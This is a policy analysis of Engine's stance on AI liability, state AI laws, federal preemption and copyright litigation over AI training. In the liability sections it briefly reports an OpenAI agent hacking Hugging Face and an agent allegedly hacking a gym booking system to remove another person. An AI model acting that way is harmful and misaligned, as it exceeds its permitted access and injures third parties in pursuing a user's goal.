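Engine's *AI policy impacts startup competitiveness*, a guide to state legislation from early 2026, called bills that would make developers liable for their customers' unlawful use of AI the "most egregious" of the proposals on high-risk AI. Engine feared that startups selling AI tools would face expensive lawsuits over "factors outside of their control", and repeated its warning that liability would make models scarcer, "especially open-source models". Andreessen Horowitz's *a guide to crafting a liability regime* likewise predicts that successful lawsuits over misuse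 could leave AI development to the richest companies.

Engine returned to the subject in autumn 2026 with a post called "Getting liability questions right matters for startup innovation". Engine introduced it by noting that policymakers "at all levels of government" were still proposing AI rules despite the midterm campaign. Pressure for liability had grown since July, when news broke that an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. In response, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) argued that courts should treat advanced AI like other activities whose dangers nobody can fully remove. That autumn, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

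Many of these proposals involve strict liability, under which a defendant pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. The owner of a tiger, for example, is often strictly liable for injuries it causes. Under negligence, the usual rule, a victim has to show that the defendant was careless. Engine's objection to liability for factors outside a startup's control applies to strict liability and to liability for other people's crimes, but it is compatible with holding a developer responsible for its own carelessness.

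*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), republished by the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, is one of the fullest arguments on the other side. It starts with harm to people who are not the product's customers. A customer who dislikes a risky product can buy another, but someone whose identity an AI agent steals never had that choice. Weil argues that AI companies will spend too little on preventing such harm unless the law makes them pay for it. Liability also compensates the victim, which a fine or a safety plan does not.

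Weil thinks negligence is too weak because courts ask narrow questions. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the driver should have taken a lighter car. In an AI case, he expects courts to check whether a company followed established safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. A strictly liable company has to consider that question itself, and it has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Governments don't have to agree in advance on how dangerous AI is, because safe systems will produce few claims.

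Weil thinks fears for innovation are overstated, because a technology as valuable as AI will attract investment even if developers pay for the harm it does. That is convincing for a company that can include expected claims in the price of its model, but less so for one that gives its model away.

Suppose an open model would bring its users $100 million in benefits and cause $10 million in harm to other people, while its developer gained $5 million from a better reputation. Publishing it would leave society $95 million better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $5 million, so it would keep the weights private. This is a better argument for Engine's position than its claim that developers lack control. But if the harm were $500 million, publishing the model would leave society $395 million worse off, and a developer with no liability would still gain $5 million.

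Some supporters of more regulation also criticize liability. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls liability after the fact inadequate on its own and in some respects "perverse", because society relies so heavily on developers to discover the risks of their own models. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance. If Engine defeats liability, it could therefore strengthen the case for the kind of rules it opposed in SB 1047.

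### Who pays for one fraud

Suppose a startup fine-tunes an open model to write sales emails. A customer uses the product to impersonate a supplier, tricks a small manufacturer into sending $400,000 to a false account, and disappears with the money.

| Rule | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Only the person who misuses the product is liable | The manufacturer, unless someone finds the customer |
| Negligence | The startup or the model's developer, if the manufacturer proves that its carelessness caused the loss; otherwise the manufacturer |
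| Strict liability for the original developer | The developer |
| Strict liability for anyone who modifies a model | The startup |
| Immunity for companies that accept audits and disclose information | The manufacturer, if the startup and developer both qualify |
| No-fault compensation | A fund, and whoever pays into it |

Engine's position is closest to the rule in the first row, which protects the startup and leaves the manufacturer to bear the loss. Under current law, the most likely rule is negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they consider the technology socially useful. Under a negligence rule, the startup would have a good defence if it had screened for fraud and acted on complaints, but it might not be able to afford to defend itself. If it lost, paying $400,000 would use up more than seven months of the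 average seed-stage budget.

Strict liability for the original developer would suit this startup better than negligence, because the manufacturer could recover its money from the developer without proving that the startup was careless. Engine considers the models that developers might withhold under such a rule but not this benefit. However, the rule would be hard to enforce against a foreign developer. If the startup had built on Kimi K3, the manufacturer would need to collect from Moonshot in China and might prefer to look for a claim against the American startup.

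*The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares several approaches, including immunity and no-fault compensation. Immunity in exchange for audits would favour large companies, since Engine lists third-party audits among the costs that startups struggle to meet. A no-fault compensation fund would pay the manufacturer quickly, but its effect on startups would depend on who had to contribute.

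Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would not make the developer pay for this fraud, because the customer intended it. The original developer would pay only when an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Axios describes a similar incident in Australia, in which a man asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If neither the user nor the startup behind such an agent had reason to expect this, the victim would have no wrongdoer to pursue, as Engine prefers. Weil's bill would make the original developer, rather than the startup, compensate the victim.

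## State AI laws, a federal standard and copyright

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires developers of frontier models to disclose their safety plans and protects whistleblowers. SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* (2025) called SB 53 a "dialed-back version" of the earlier bill that would add cost and uncertainty, though less than SB 1047 would have. The same post repeated Engine's outdated complaint that SB 1047 required a safety determination before training.

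New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. Engine thought the bill was closer to SB 1047 because it held developers responsible for harms that users or malicious actors caused, and predicted that developers would restrict their models in response. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version that closely follows SB 53. In 2026 Illinois became the third state with such a law, SB 315. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), SB 315 has transparency rules similar to those in the other two laws but, like SB 1047, also mandates audits by outside firms, which begin in 2028.

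### Whether the costs reach startups

These laws regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. Engine objects that such a standard "still impacts the startups that build on top of them", because developers will charge more or offer fewer models. But Engine's reviews of the 2025 and 2026 legislative sessions contain no example of a model that became more expensive or that a developer withdrew because of these laws, and no estimate of how much prices might rise.

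To illustrate such an estimate with invented figures, suppose audits and paperwork cost a developer $20 million a year, and it sells $4 billion worth of access to its models. Passing on the whole cost would raise prices by half a percent, so a startup spending $5,000 a month on a model would pay $25 more a month. A smaller developer with sales of $100 million would have to raise its prices by 20 percent to recover the same sum, and would probably lose customers. Startups might therefore suffer more from losing a cheap supplier than from a price rise at a large one. Engine's argument would be stronger if it could show that smaller developers were giving up on frontier models because of these laws.

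OpenAI had opposed similar state bills but endorsed the one in Illinois, describing it as a kind of reverse federalism in which a few large states set the national standard. Its support suggests that it can bear the cost of complying, and is consistent with Engine's suspicion that the shared template "may suit the largest developers". Still, three states adopting similar rules is a step towards the uniformity Engine wants, and a developer can reuse much of its compliance work across all three.

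### What a patchwork means for a small company

Engine has a stronger case against laws on particular uses of AI, because these laws apply to startups directly. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, the first broad state law on AI, would have covered a startup that sells résumé-screening software, for example, because it treated employment as a "high-risk" area, along with education, health, housing and finance. It would have required companies in these areas to manage risks, assess their systems' impact every year and notify the people affected.

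Colorado postponed the Act from February to June 30, 2026. A lawsuit followed, the US Justice Department joined it, and a court paused enforcement. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 189, which replaced the Act with lighter notice and disclosure duties that start in January 2027. Any startup that had prepared for the June deadline had spent money on duties that never took effect.

If the startup also has customers in California, it may have to follow the rules on automated decisions that the state's privacy agency finalised in September 2025. These apply when software substantially replaces human judgment in areas such as hiring. Engine reports that the agency expected startups to pay tens of thousands of dollars initially, with further costs later, and that economists thought these estimates too low. That is a serious expense for a company with $55,000 a month. In 2025, Virginia Governor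 Glenn Youngkin vetoed a bill similar to Colorado's, saying it would be especially hard on startups without "large legal compliance departments".

Some differences between state chatbot laws matter much more than others. Lawmakers in 34 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and at least a dozen became law. Engine's larger figure of more than 1,500 AI bills in 45 states also counts bills introduced, not just those enacted, so companies have to obey far fewer laws than that. Washington's HB 2225 requires companion chatbots to tell users they are not human and to respond when someone expresses thoughts of self-harm. California and New York have similar rules, so a startup can build these features once and use them in all three states.

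Coverage and enforcement are harder to standardise. Engine says Georgia's SB 540 covers chatbots embedded in other platforms, and Oregon's SB 1546 lets individuals sue. A startup selling a chatbot tutor might need a lawyer to work out which of these laws applies, and in Oregon it could face lawsuits it can't afford to defend. But the right to sue also gives an injured user a remedy when the state's attorney general does not act.

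### Engine's conditions for preemption

Engine wants a single national framework for AI. In 2025, congressional Republicans tried to use their budget bill to make certain federal funds conditional on states not enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The attempt collapsed after Senator Marsha Blackburn backed out of a deal with Senator Ted Cruz. Supporters then failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. In December, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to lead a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

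The White House followed in March 2026 with a list of recommendations for Congress. Engine's *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress* welcomed the call to override unduly burdensome state laws, especially the proposal to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. It also supported the recommendations against creating a new AI regulator and for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under relaxed rules.

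Engine had reservations too. It feared Congress would turn a recommendation on "age assurance" into a broad duty to verify users' ages, which would add costs and threaten privacy. It also thought a ban on government interference based on "ideology" should not be absolute. It said a résumé tool should not favour "lacrosse-playing candidates named Jared", and civil rights enforcers should ensure high-risk tools account for historical bias in their training data.

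Engine wrote that preemption would probably have to come with a "robust—but balanced—federal AI rulebook", and in June it asked Congress for consistent consumer protections and duties for companies. Engine is more specific about what the rulebook should leave out, such as liability for other people's misuse, than about which protections it should include.

### The Federal Trade Commission's proposal

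In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a different way to challenge state laws. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would use Section 5 against companies that steer an AI system's outputs towards undisclosed objectives instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect. The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the state had replaced two months earlier, as an example of a law that appears to coerce companies into altering outputs. It said such a law was "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

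If the résumé startup adjusts its rankings because a state law requires it to prevent discrimination, the FTC might call the adjustment deceptive, but the state might sue if the startup removed it. The startup couldn't be sure which to obey until a court decided whether federal law overrode the state's. Engine (2026) told the FTC that treating the two sets of duties as irreconcilable would probably leave AI startups in "an untenable position" and work against national uniformity. Engine supports preemption, but evidently not a policy that leaves state laws in force while threatening companies that follow them.

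The dilemma may be less severe than Engine feared. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to also comply with the FTC Act. Since the proposal concerns undisclosed objectives, the startup might avoid trouble by telling customers how and why it adjusts its rankings. A small company would still need legal advice before relying on that.

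The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer and privacy group, objected to the proposal for a different reason. EPIC (2026) argued that obeying a law that protects people from AI is not deceptive, that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws, and that the agency was trying to halt protections that state legislators had enacted. Preemption by Congress raises the same concern. If Congress overrode state AI laws before writing its own, Washington State could no longer require a chatbot to respond to a suicidal teenager, and Colorado could no longer require its new notices. General laws against fraud and discrimination would remain, but they might not require either. Engine's condition answers this objection only if the federal protections are comparably strong and take effect at the same time as the preemption.

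### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, meant to combine preemption with federal rules. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the bill would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

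The draft would give developers more uniform rules, as Engine wants, but it includes the kind of audits that Engine expects to raise startups' costs. If the freeze covered only laws on developing AI, it would do little for the résumé startup, because state rules on hiring software would stay in force. It would suspend laws like SB 53, which few startups have to obey.

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reports that the text was released as a discussion draft to gather comments before a bill is introduced. On July 23, House members introduced its provisions on audits and transparency as a separate bipartisan bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In mid-September, Congress was still considering dozens of AI bills (Bullis, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). Bills that the current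 Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will expire.

### AB 412 and records of training data

Engine makes a similar argument about cost against AB 412, a California bill that would require developers of generative AI to identify, track and record the registered copyright holders of the works they use in training. In a letter to a California Senate committee, Engine called this infeasible and warned of massive penalties for startups. Engine said in its June review of state laws that training datasets are so broad and varied that startups have neither the technical means nor the money to comply.

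This is a problem for a company that trains on text from the web. Copyright arises as soon as someone writes something down, registration is optional, and a web page rarely shows whether its author registered it. A developer would have to match an enormous number of documents to registrations that may list different titles or owners. A startup that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records would have far fewer works to trace, unless the bill also made it responsible for the original model's training data.

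Supporters of disclosure reply that authors can't ask for payment or sue if they don't know that a developer used their books. A California law in force since January 2026 already requires developers to describe their training data, but only at a high level. A description like that is much cheaper to produce but much less useful to an author looking for one book. AB 412 had reached the state Senate by June 2026.

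### Fair use and the price of a licence

Fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, largely determines whether developers have to pay the authors they identify. Courts weigh four factors, including whether the copying is transformative (serves a new purpose) and how it affects the market for the original. Engine believes training a model on copyrighted works is lawful. The White House agreed in its March recommendations but wanted to leave the question to the courts. Engine would prefer policymakers to settle it, because litigation is expensive and prolongs uncertainty for startups.

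In comments that Tummarello submitted to the Copyright Office in October 2023, Engine wrote that large technology companies have "troves of in-house data" and the bargaining power to buy more, while startups often have to look elsewhere for data that may be subject to copyright claims. Requiring licences would therefore cost startups more in proportion to their size. In its guide to copyright and model training, Engine adds that frontier developers would pass on the cost of licences, and that developers of open models would probably stop releasing them for free with documentation of their training.

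The risk of a lawsuit is easier to quantify. For works registered in time, American law generally sets minimum damages of $750 per infringed work, even if the owner can't prove any loss. A startup that infringed 1,000 such works could owe at least $750,000, more than the average seed-stage company spends in a year. Even the cost of defending a case can be too much for a startup. In May 2020, Thomson Reuters sued ROSS Intelligence, a small company building a legal search engine, over training material that contained Thomson Reuters' summaries of court rulings. ROSS shut down in 2021 during the expensive legal battle, according to Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025). The federal appeals court ruled in the case on September 29, 2026, about five years after ROSS closed.

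Rightsholders deny that licensing is impractical for small firms. Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing Isn’t the Enemy of AI Innovation, It’s the Backbone* names Bria.ai, Moonvalley, ProRata and KLAY Vision among the smaller AI companies that have made licensing deals. The alliance argues that letting other companies take the same kinds of material for free distorts competition. These deals are a good answer to any claim that no startup can afford licences. Companies that have paid for licences also have a commercial reason to want their competitors to pay.

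That answer is harder to extend to large language models, which need far more text from far more owners. The law professor Matthew Sag concludes in an essay on licensing that developers could not train the most advanced models on licensed and public-domain works alone, though he cautions that this does not settle whether training is fair use. A collective body might let developers pay many owners at once, but Sag expects that it would pay almost only the large rightsholders who already have deals. Engine opposes another version of this idea, the White House's suggestion that Congress exempt groups of rightsholders from antitrust law so that they can negotiate together. Engine calls such groups "cartels" and fears they would have even more power over startups. But a single negotiation could be cheaper for a startup than thousands of separate ones, a benefit that Engine doesn't weigh.

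### The OpenAI litigation

The most important test of these arguments is a group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in New York. The plaintiffs include the New York Times and the Authors Guild. In autumn 2026 both sides asked Stein to rule on fair use without a trial, and outside groups sent him 56 briefs. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and eight for neither side.

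*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Engine filed its brief with the Developers Alliance, and that OpenAI included it in a published selection of supportive filings. Engine said the brief showed how the outcome could affect startups, even though the parties include some of the largest AI companies and rightsholders. But PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that a group of AI startups filed in support of the authors and publishers. Engine can therefore speak for startups that want to train without licences, but not for all AI startups.

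The Justice Department had sided with OpenAI on September 1 in its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which began with the national interest in a strong and competitive AI industry. The statement called training "extraordinarily" transformative, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The government wanted courts to judge copying during training separately from what a model later produces, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. On that view, a chatbot that reproduced a news article might infringe copyright even if its training did not.

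The government also rejected "market dilution", the theory that training harms authors if many AI-generated books crowd out theirs, even when none copies a protected passage. Authors Alliance, which supports fair use, called this "ordinary competition". The Association of American Publishers warned that its members could lose sales to books built on their own works. A ruling based on dilution could especially hurt startups that build writing tools, since they would struggle to predict how their products might affect a whole market.

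The Copyright Alliance (2026) replied in its own brief that training has no transformative purpose and that, even if it did, this would not be enough to establish fair use. It cited deals such as Amazon's with the New York Times as evidence that developers can buy licences, and argued that unlicensed copying therefore costs owners income. It also argued that knowingly using pirated copies should weigh heavily against fair use. That last argument is separate from Engine's concern about the price of licences, since a startup can avoid pirate libraries without negotiating with every author on the web.

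Two federal judges ruled on AI training in 2025, and OpenAI now relies on both cases, but the judges reasoned differently, and one introduced the dilution theory. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first on the question in the federal circuit that includes New York, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims. In October Stein excluded a study suggesting that AI-generated books were displacing human-written ones, after OpenAI accused its author of hiding a funding conflict, which the author denies. Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the parties' last briefs were due on November 6, with oral arguments to follow. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that Stein accepted the 56 outside briefs that day. He had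 not yet ruled on fair use.
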